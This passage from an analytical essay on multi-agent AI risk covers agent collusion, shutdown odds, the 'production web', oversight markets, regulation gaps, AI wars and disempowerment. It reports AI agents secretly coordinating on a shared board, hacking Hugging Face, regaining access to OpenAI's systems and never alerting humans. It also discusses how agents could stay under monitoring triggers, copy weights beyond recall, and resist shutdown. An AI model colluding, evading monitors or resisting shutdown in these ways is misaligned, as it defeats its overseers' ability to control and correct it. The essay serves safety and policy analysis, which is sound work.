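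But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. The company believes that the unauthorised communication began when models carried habits from this training into tasks they were supposed to do alone. It also found that such communication became more frequent during one training run. If OpenAI is right, these agents cooperated because of how they were trained, and copies of a model trained differently might have ignored the board.

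The agents' behaviour also depended on their setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in the public ChatGPT service. OpenAI was measuring hacking rather than cooperation, but the result shows how far an agent's behaviour can change without any change to the model. A group whose behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions lacks the stable aims that make Shulman's superorganisms dangerous.

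The agents on the board were also an unusual sample. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part. Those that found the board had usually been stuck on impossible tasks, and the incident's main drivers were agents that put an enormous amount of effort into reasoning. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes persistent agents with the same problem. Copies with easier tasks might have had no reason to join.

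Controlled experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of copying. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language models play a game in which one player can give resources to another, who receives twice as much as the giver loses. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player can gain by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. Players could see how others had recently behaved. After each generation, the most successful players survived and passed their strategies on to new players.

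Each society consisted of copies of a single model. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with much more than copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than copies of GPT-4o. When players could also pay to punish each other, only the Claude societies benefited. Results could also vary considerably between runs with the same model. So identical copies can fail to cooperate when each has its own score.

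Piatti and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in *Cooperate or Collapse*, where five agents shared a resource such as a lake of fish. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's fishing doubles. The agents can take 10 tons each every month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 20, no fish are left. Most models soon exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

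The models in both experiments date from 2024 and are far weaker than those in the Hugging Face attack, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The difference in incentives is more useful. The fishing agents each wanted a larger share of something limited, while the ExploitGym agents wanted a trick that all of them could use. The ExploitGym copies held together well, but their situation was much easier. A group that had seized computers or money would eventually face the fishing agents' situation, unless its members cared about the group's total and not about who held it.

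There is less evidence on mixed groups. GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the same board as the research model, and one of them repeated an attack that the research model had developed. On 19 July, copies of another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. These agents benefited from each other's work although they were not all copies of one model. But all three models came from OpenAI and probably shared much of their training, and the last may simply have used what it found. These cases don't show whether AIs from rival companies, with different training, would cooperate.

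## Who could stop either of them, and which precautions help

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Stopping the models was easy because one company controlled them and they did not resist.

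A single self-improving system might be just as easy to stop while it runs only in its owner's data centres. It becomes harder to stop once it has copied itself elsewhere, because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up its trained neural network, after they have left the owner's control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for AI companies, gives signatories five days to report a model that has transferred its own weights out of secure storage. That may be too slow in a fast takeoff. In the growth model with k equal to 2, an AI that is ten days from the point where the formula diverges doubles its intelligence in the next five days.

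Having more copies also makes a shutdown less likely to succeed. Suppose an emergency shutdown has a 99 per cent chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others. If the system runs in three places, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If it runs in 700 places, the chance is 99.9 per cent. A single system that has spread this widely is as hard to stop as a group. But the chances are not independent if all 700 copies rent computers from the same company, which could cut them all off at once.

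A group can also have a single owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts groups by the authority their members have in common, from agents all run by a single organisation to agents that meet in open environments where nobody is in charge. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have stopped them if it had noticed in time.

Stopping a group of agents is much harder in an open environment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that an agent may have passed parts of its work to others, so an overseer who wants to stop the work has to trace every part of it, wherever it is running. Removing the leaders may not be enough either, as Hugging Face found when the attack's main coordinators stopped but other agents remained. A group like this has no member whose order the rest would obey, unlike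 an army, which usually stops fighting when its commander surrenders.

### The arithmetic of dissent

Outsiders can stop a group only if they know about it, and one of its members might tell them. Suppose 700 agents are secretly working together and each has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^700 = 99.9 per cent

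Now suppose the 700 are identical copies that face the same situation and react to it in the same way. The 1 per cent then measures our uncertainty about what this model would do. Either all 700 raise the alarm or none do, so the chance of an alarm is 1 per cent however many copies there are. If the agents instead come from five lineages (families of models with separate origins), the group makes five independent decisions.

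| The 700 agents | Independent decisions | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 700 | 99.9% |
| Copies of 69 unrelated models | 69 | 50% |
| Copies of 5 unrelated models | 5 | 4.9% |
| Copies of 1 model | 1 | 1% |

The behaviour of real copies is partly correlated. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may raise an alarm when another doesn't. Suppose copies of a model never raise an alarm in nine situations out of ten, but in the tenth each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so. Each agent's average chance is then 1 per cent. Among 700 agents, at least one is almost certain to raise an alarm in the tenth situation, but none will in the other nine. The overall chance of an alarm is therefore about 10 per cent, and adding another 7,000 agents wouldn't change it.

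In this example, the correlation between any two agents' decisions is only about 0.09, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. Even this weak correlation reduces the chance of an alarm from 99.9 per cent to 10 per cent. Adding members helps only in situations where this kind of agent might speak up at all, so the correlation between them matters more than their number.

If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling a human, the probability that none would do so would have been less than one in a thousand. Apparently none did, so either each agent's chance of reporting the attack was much lower than 1 per cent, or the agents tended to stay silent for the same reasons.

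Developers could also use the correlation to their advantage. If they trained a model so that its chance of reporting rose from 1 per cent to 50, a group of identical copies would be as likely to raise an alarm as a group of 69 unrelated models that each had a 1 per cent chance. But the training would have to work in the situation that mattered, and any flaw in it could stop every copy from reporting. People would also have to take the alarm seriously. If each of 700 agents raised a false alarm on one day in a hundred, the owner would receive about seven false alarms a day.

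A single system has no fellow members to report it, so any warning would have to come from the people who work on it or from other AIs. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies not to punish staff for reporting dangers and to tell them every year how to do so. This safeguard weakens as AI takes over the research, because fewer people see what is going on.

### The production web

An alarm also helps little if everybody already knows what is happening and nobody can stop it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes such a case, the "production web".

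In his story, technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Each company tries, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its own industry. People get plenty of cheap goods at first, but the companies eventually stop needing human customers and use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

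Critch explains why the usual authorities fail to prevent this:

- Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
- Regulators lose track of the companies' dealings when they stop using ordinary banks.
- Courts find it hard to identify any harm, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are better off, and prices are very low.
- In another version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

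By the time people want to shut the web down, they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch tells the production web story several times, changing who does what. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the outcome is the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look at something, the others walk on and the straggler catches up. Competition has a similar effect in the production web. When one company slows down, others take its business, so shutting down one company or correcting one AI changes very little.

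Companies in the production web have different goals and compete for customers, unlike the members of a superorganism. They have no secret plan for a member to reveal and no common goal that people could try to change. The danger from a superorganism would be over if its members came to care about humans, but a single company in the production web that came to care about them might just go out of business.

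Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, describe a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch. Next time, fewer captains will want to turn back. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face the same temptation, without the laws and reputations that restrain people.

One reader of Critch's post asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would harm them. Such a company could automate everything, trade with the others and still spend its profits on what its owners wanted. This is a strong objection to the idea that competition alone would kill everyone. But Critch also assumes that the companies are run by AIs whose real aims came from being trained to be productive, and that nobody understands those aims. Without that assumption, shareholders might still fail to protect something they all share,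 such as clean air, but they would have much more power to stop the process. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

Another reader argued that slower progress would make a single AI much less dangerous but would help less against failures like this one. If that is right, the production web matters most when AI develops gradually. Critch also describes a fast version, in which software organisations that bargain automatically make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Three of these organisations later divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict.

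### Should AI be spread out or concentrated?

A single system is less likely to gain control if many developers have AIs of similar ability. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may be distributed anyway, appearing first as a "patchwork AGI", a network of specialised agents that can together do any intellectual task though none can alone. They argue that this might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate what passes between the agents instead of having to understand the workings of one mind.

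One proposal is to have agents work in a controlled market. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before doing risky work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously. Limits on any agent's or group's computing power and influence would prevent a monopoly.

This would work only as long as the agents stayed inside the market, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that every useful connection to the outside is also a possible way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes between markets sealed off from the human economy and markets open to it. It notes that an open market nobody designed amounts to AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. That will happen by default, so the controlled market would have to attract companies that could use their agents elsewhere with fewer restrictions.

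Spreading AI among more developers would also increase competition, which drives the production web. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, less careful agents may win its business. They suggest safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more, but customers would have to be willing to pay the extra.

With more developers, more people might notice a danger, but the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe also rises. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9 per cent a year with five developers and 39 per cent with fifty.

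Concentrating AI in a few hands would make a production web less likely and relieve some of the pressure to cut corners. A project without close rivals could pause for a year to fix a problem, and a government could shut it down with one order. But concentration also increases the danger from a single system and from a united group of copies. If the shutdown order came too late, there would be no comparable AI to resist the system. The project would probably staff itself with copies of its best model, and these might form the kind of superorganism that Shulman describes.

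Spreading AI across many companies reduces the danger from copies that act together only if developers train different models. If fifty companies run agents based on the same model, those agents share a lineage even though they have different owners.

The two policies could be combined. A few well-supervised developers could train the most capable models, which would limit the number of places where something could go badly wrong. Outside bodies would have the power to stop those developers. This would still leave enormous power with a few companies or governments, and the outside bodies would have to be independent of them.

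### How different are different models?

AIs from different companies resemble each other more than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If several equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging n of their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

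n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models could raise that to only 1.3. A large group of people with an r of 0.2 would be equivalent to almost 5.

A broader comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models often choose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, pairs of models in that comparison agreed about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as AI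 improves.

Models that get the same questions wrong may not be willing to keep the same secrets. Two models might share a gap in their knowledge of history but react very differently to a plan to break into a hospital's computers. Still, these results make it risky to treat models from five companies as five independent lineages.

Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement between AIs as a possible warning sign, especially in an unfamiliar situation. It suggests having their work checked by people, fixed rules or models trained in very different ways. It acknowledges that a varied group may be less efficient or consistent.

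Using diverse models would do little to slow an intelligence explosion, but it would let people use other AIs to check the leading one. If all the AIs had learned the same mistaken idea of what people want, they might approve each other's work.

### Watching communication between agents

Tomašev and colleagues want the market to record dealings between agents in a log that nobody can alter. Overseers would map which agents work together and look for any tightly connected cluster that was gaining resources and solving problems none of its members could solve alone. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange, would slow particular agents or, in an emergency, pause everything that wasn't essential.

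The breakers would have to be automatic, as the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 shows. Trading programs reacted to each other and temporarily cut the value of shares by almost $1 trillion within minutes, although none had malfunctioned. People could not have read the relevant messages in time to intervene.

If a trigger were a fixed limit, agents monitored for long enough would learn to stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. People would also need AIs to read most of the agents' messages. If those AIs came from the same lineage as the agents, they might overlook the same things or share the agents' reasons for keeping quiet.

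Reading the messages AIs send each other would reveal little about some groups. Tomašev and colleagues mention experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without sending each other any messages. Copies of one model might also act together without communicating, by working out what the others would do. In the production web, the messages would be ordinary business contracts, which would only confirm what everyone already knew.

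A single system also produces no messages between agents for overseers to read. Overseers could monitor how much computing power it used, what it bought and whom it contacted, but this would reveal less about its plans than a group's discussions would. Strict limits on communication between agents could make this problem worse. If teams became too difficult to run, developers would have more reason to put all the work into one large model, whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

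Some of the proposed circuit breakers would help against both threats. A pause that takes effect when an AI suddenly performs much better on tests, or acquires a large share of the available computing power, doesn't depend on how many agents are involved. Such a pause seems a better precaution than monitoring only for suspicious conversations, as long as the overseers can enforce it and are willing to tolerate false alarms.

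### Do any rules cover groups of agents?

The EU's rules partly cover groups of AIs. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, Nugteren notes that the Code of Practice lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that companies should test for in their models. But testing one model at a time can't reveal behaviour that arises only when models interact. In one experiment she cites, using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced software with security flaws in 43 per cent of cases, compared with below 3 per cent when researchers used either model alone.

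The AI Act also requires companies to analyse how some of their systems interact with others. Each company can see only its own part, and Nugteren finds no arrangement for combining what they see. Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 treat several agents as one system if they jointly serve a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, such as making a hiring decision, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the system into harmless-looking pieces. The guidelines don't cover agents that belong to different companies and have no common purpose, and many agents don't count as high-risk.

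Accident reporting has the same gap. The Code of Practice asks companies to name "the model involved" and describe the chain of events. Developers of the largest models report to the EU's AI Office, while companies that build high-risk systems report to national authorities. If agents from four companies caused an accident together, several offices might each receive a report covering only part of what happened.

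Even with all the records, working out who was responsible can be hard. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, the best AI system identified the agent that caused a team's failure only 53.5 per cent of the time, and the step where things went wrong 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and remained unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them.

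The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves have similar limits. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (June 2026) says that these frameworks partly address the dangers of more capable agents. But it warns that agents may together do things that the frameworks don't anticipate and that nobody can assess by testing a model alone. The paper, which came out the month before the Hugging Face attack, recommends better tests of groups of agents.

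Newer proposals still focus mainly on individual models. *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that Anthropic has proposed a US law that would let a court stop a model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Much would depend on whether the law also covered groups of models that are individually harmless. The same article reports that Italy now presumes an AI caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise, which could help victims when nobody can tell which agent was to blame. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that gaps in liability remain, especially for companies that develop models.

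One solution would be to treat a group of agents as a single legal person. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, discusses his idea that companies and states can be agents with goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law already makes a firm responsible for what its employees do together. This could work for a superorganism that had an owner or assets a court could seize. It would not work for the production web, because each company would be a separate legal person acting lawfully, and the web as a whole would have no aims or property.

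### A global authority

National rules are of limited use if companies can move to countries without them. Bariach and Law draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people without a common ruler live in constant conflict and escape it by giving up some of their freedom to a sovereign. A global authority could stop a dangerous project in any country. It could also set common rules, so that countries couldn't gain by relaxing their own. Competition of that kind defeats regulators in Critch's story.

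A global authority is therefore the only one of these precautions that could deal directly with a single system, a superorganism and the production web. But a body strong enough to stop every group of AIs would itself be a singleton, the kind of all-powerful decision-maker it was meant to prevent. It would also need its own AIs to keep up with those it supervised, perhaps organized like the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, might capture the central systems that enforce the rules and turn them into a weapon.

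Governments are far from creating such a body. Biometric Update describes voluntary arrangements in the United States and binding duties in California and the EU. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to prepare for further talks in May 2027.

An authority would be less dangerous if it could stop AI systems but not run them, and if several bodies shared this power. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend more than one independent overseer. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of being captured by the AIs or companies it supervises. If any one of them can order a halt, a necessary halt is blocked only if all five are captured, a chance of one in 100,000. If all five must agree, one captured overseer can block a halt, and the chance rises to 41 per cent.

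Under the first rule, a single corrupt overseer could shut down a rival's harmless system, so the world would need a quick way to review each halt. The figures also depend on the five bodies failing independently. If they all relied on copies of one AI model to monitor events, a single flaw could mislead all five.

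## What ordinary people can expect when no power dominates

If nobody creates a global authority and no AI or group of AIs takes control of the world, several powers remain, each strong enough to stop the others from dominating. Sotala warned in 2012 that this balance would be little comfort to ordinary people caught in the crossfire.

He didn't develop the remark beyond a single sentence. His reasoning seems to be that a balance of power protects only the powers. Each is safe because it could do great damage to an attacker, but the people living between them can't threaten that. No country dominated Europe in 1914, but Germany still invaded neutral Belgium, which lay on its route to France.

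An AI power could also harm people without wanting to rule them. It might destroy their cities while fighting a rival, take over the jobs they depend on for income, or give away their land in a peace deal.

### How little power a catastrophe takes

An AI needs far less power to cause a catastrophe than to control the world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala argues that an AI could be unremarkable at most things and still gain a major strategic advantage with one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. He points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could already start a world war. He adds that such capabilities could emerge at any point between today's narrow AI and superintelligence.

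How much ability it takes to cause mass harm depends on the world's defences. An engineered virus might kill millions of people if a vaccine took a year to make, but far fewer if it took a week.

Sotala suggests that an attacking AI might only want enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs, not to take over. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs with aims that conflict with human values, and the AIs attack early because they fear each other. No AI ever dominates, and people eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage.

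A catastrophe that most people survive could also make a worse one more likely. Sotala uses "global turbulence" for a period when existing institutions struggle and long-term planning becomes difficult. A government that had just lost ten million citizens would probably supervise its next AI project badly.

### One large risk or a small one every year

The danger of a standoff also builds up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single takeover carries a one-time 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a standoff carries a risk of 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe during t years of standoff is

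1 − 0.99^t

This passes 30 per cent after about 36 years and 50 per cent after 69, and reaches 63 per cent after a century.

People alive at the start might still prefer the standoff, because its catastrophes tend to come later. Someone with 40 years left to live could expect 28 years without a catastrophe if the takeover happened immediately (70 per cent of 40), but about 33 in the standoff. The takeover offers more safe years only over periods longer than about 75 years.

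The comparison also assumes that both catastrophes are equally bad. If the takeover killed all eight billion people, a 30 per cent risk would mean 2.4 billion expected deaths. If each catastrophe in the standoff killed 100 million, a risk of 1 per cent a year would mean about a million expected deaths a year, which would take 2,400 years to reach the same total. The crossfire argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for a standoff but not to prefer a takeover.

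Reducing the yearly risk makes a large difference:

| Yearly risk | Years until the total risk passes 30% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 12 |
| 1% | 36 |
| 0.5% | 72 |
| 0.1% | 357 |

If the annual risk started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total would stay below 14 per cent however long the standoff lasted. Better defences against viruses and hacking would lower the risk from every attacker. Other precautions depend on how the harm would come about.

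### War between AI powers

A war usually leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, so it is puzzling that rational powers fight. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on a 1995 answer by the political scientist James Fearon. Rational powers may fight because they hide information from each other, can't make binding promises, or commit themselves to incompatible demands.

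Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of resources, and A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A weak B would accept 30 units. A strong B would go to war if A offered less than 50, and A would get only 30 from that war. If A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B is weak, then offering 30 units gives A an average of

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60

Offering 50 would leave A with only 50, so A makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-four risk of war. A strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength, but the proof might reveal a weakness that A could exploit.

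A power that expects to fall behind has another reason to fight. Suppose A and B are now evenly matched, like the paperclip and staple AIs, so each can get 50 units from a deal or expect 40 from a war that destroys 20. But A expects B to grow so strong within a year that B would win nine wars out of ten. B would then expect 72 units from a war and would never offer A more than 28. A therefore does better to attack now, when it can expect 40. Both would prefer B to promise an equal split forever, but A can't rely on the promise unless B has a way to commit itself to keeping it. The faster AIs improve, the more often rivals will face this problem.

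Advanced AIs may be much better than governments at solving such problems. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of them, with the copies reporting only what both sides need to reach a deal. However, AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other this way, and redesigning themselves to be easier to inspect could take too long. The danger might therefore be greatest early on, when AIs negotiate about as badly as people do.

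Inspection helps less when demands are incompatible. If A and B have each vowed to fight unless they get 60 units, learning that both are sincere comes too late to prevent a fight. Clifton suggests that AIs could adopt fallback rules in advance for settling disputes when their main commitments clash.

Developers could also avoid training AIs to be spiteful. If they reward an AI for beating its opponents rather than for doing well, it can gain by harming a rival even if it also does some harm to itself. Clifton is less confident that making AIs better at committing to future actions would help, because an AI whose threats are more believable might make more of them.

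This analysis measures a war's losses by their value to the AIs. Suppose the 20 units destroyed by the war include the farmland that feeds a billion people. AIs that don't care about people would still count the loss as 20 units. A superorganism like the one in Shulman's war example would hardly mind losing most of its own members. AIs loyal to people would count human deaths, but the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that even they might fail to reach a deal.

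One forum commenter speculated that AI wars might consist mostly of hacking and manoeuvring, with the loser giving up before anyone destroyed much property. That would be better than a nuclear war, but shutting down water and electricity supplies could still kill many people.

### Losing income and influence without a war

People could also lose their security while the powers are at peace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. As AIs take over this work, governments and companies have less reason to treat people well.

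In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. Suppose consumer spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, people spend 1.8 times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 7 per cent. Most companies would then have little reason to care what people want.

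Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet their basic needs. Suppose AI companies buy so much land and energy that food prices rise by 5 per cent a year over the same 30 years. By the end, people spend 1.8 times as much but can buy only about 42 per cent as much food. Official statistics might still show a booming economy.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

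Competition between states makes this process harder to stop. A country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that puts AIs in charge. So the rivalry that stops any state from dominating also gives every state a reason to rely less on its people. The companies Critch describes automate under the same kind of pressure, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture.

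Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly resist. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He argues that people act on their expectations. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their income and influence may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

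Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt that people could coordinate well enough. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. The disagreement with Jedlička is partly about timing. A general strike can stop a country that runs on human labour but not one that runs on AI, so his objection is strong for the early years and weaker later. It also isn't entirely reassuring, because he expects that resistance could lead to major social conflict that might also hurt bystanders.

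### Deals over people's heads

People might try to protect themselves by helping one power against another. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo described what happened to the local allies of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Many local groups resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala had sheltered Cortés after an earlier defeat. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of them too. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook account, also says that Cortés later asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him.

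The Spanish needed these allies badly until the capital fell, and much less afterwards. An AI power's need for human supporters might change in the same way. If it needed their factories or votes to defeat a rival, its reason to keep its promises to them would last only as long as the rival was a threat.

Divisions among the Spanish did not save the people they conquered. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him and was twice the size of his own, and the conquerors of Peru later fought each other. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves.

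Several readers objected that smallpox explains much of the Spanish success, and Macmillan gives the disease as much weight as weapons and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox did not reach the Aztecs until Cortés's campaign was well under way and that it killed his allies too. His third example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of an epidemic. Kokotajlo isn't a historian, and he says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

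The comparison has the same weakness as the one with horses, since the Tlaxcalans did not create the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans also did not lose everything. The Spanish king granted Tlaxcala the title of city in 1535, and its council later commissioned a huge painted record of the conquest to support its appeal for more rights. Some weaker countries have avoided conquest. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence by modernising quickly.

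Allies have the most bargaining power before the war is won. People who support an AI power should therefore insist, while it still needs their help, on protection that it can't easily withdraw later, such as control over its computers.

Making AIs better at bargaining might prevent wars, but it could make this problem worse by helping rivals to agree at people's expense.

### How rivalry could protect people

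A power with rivals may need human support for years. Kulveit and colleagues note that competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people, because governments that needed motivated soldiers and skilled workers had reasons to extend political rights and pay for schools. An AI power that needed people to run its factories would have similar reasons to treat them well.

AIs might also stop each other from taking over. One forum writer compares them to crabs in a bucket, which pull down any crab that is about to climb out. If one AI were close to defeating everyone, the others might help people stop it.

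The same writer argues that rivalry would make some AIs attack too early, and that their failures would warn people. In the writer's model, AIs first have to defeat humanity and then fight each other until one is left. If all are equally strong, an AI's chance of ending up in control is

its chance of defeating humanity ÷ the number of AIs

Suppose the first AI has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity. If that chance grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, waiting a year reduces its overall chance, allowing for rivals, from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. It should therefore attack at once, and will almost certainly fail. If its chance doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, it should wait until it is nearly certain to win. Rivalry therefore pushes AIs that improve slowly to reveal themselves early, but gives much less warning of those that improve fast.

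Warnings could also do great harm. If a hundred AIs each attacked with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, unless people learned from the early failures. Even the failures might kill millions. The writer adds that an AI could arrange for a rival to launch a limited attack, hoping that frightened governments would slow the development of new competitors. The model also assumes that every AI wants the whole world. AIs with more modest aims would have less reason to attack early.

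Law might give AIs a reason not to attack. *AI rights for human safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the fact that companies own their AIs. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can't pursue its goals once it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist. Each side then does best by defeating the other quickly.

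A right not to be shut down would do little to solve this, because people couldn't convincingly promise to respect it forever. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for cancer. If they went to war, both sides would lose all their future trades.

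This works better the longer both sides expect peace to last. Suppose trade is worth 5 units a year to an AI, and a successful attack would be worth 60. If peace has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average and is worth 100 units, so the AI keeps trading. If the chance is 10 per cent, peace is worth only 50, and the AI attacks.

Having several AI powers could make peace less valuable, because a war between two AIs could also end everyone's trade with people. Salib and Goldstein model a conflict between humans and AIs, not one between AIs. They call the proposed rights "not a panacea". The rights would protect people only while people had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell for longer than many expect, because an AI that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to them.

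Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already has ways to balance competing rights, and that fair procedures would still allow a shutdown. Such procedures might also help keep the peace, because an AI that expects to be switched off only if it is proven dangerous can count on more years of trade than one that people can switch off whenever they like. But a legal right to shut down an AI is of little use if the AI has already copied itself to places people can't reach.

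### Would a dominant power be any better?

A dominant power could end wars between rivals. It could also slow automation or guarantee everyone an income without worrying that a competitor would overtake it. If it wanted people to do well, they would probably be much safer than in a standoff.

If a single dominant power had bad aims, people would have nothing to bargain with. An indifferent power might take the land and energy they live on, and a human dictator with an army of AIs could do the same. In a standoff between rival powers, people have at least some bargaining power until the rivals can do without them.

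People could use that time to improve the chance that a later dominant power has good aims. Suppose that a takeover today would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that ten years of research could halve this. If a standoff during those ten years carried a risk of 1 per cent a year, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99^10 × 0.85 = 23 per cent

Waiting would then be safer than an immediate takeover. But if the research achieved nothing, the total risk would rise to 37 per cent. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the later risk below about 22.6 per cent. Rivals racing each other may not spend much of the ten years making their AIs safer.
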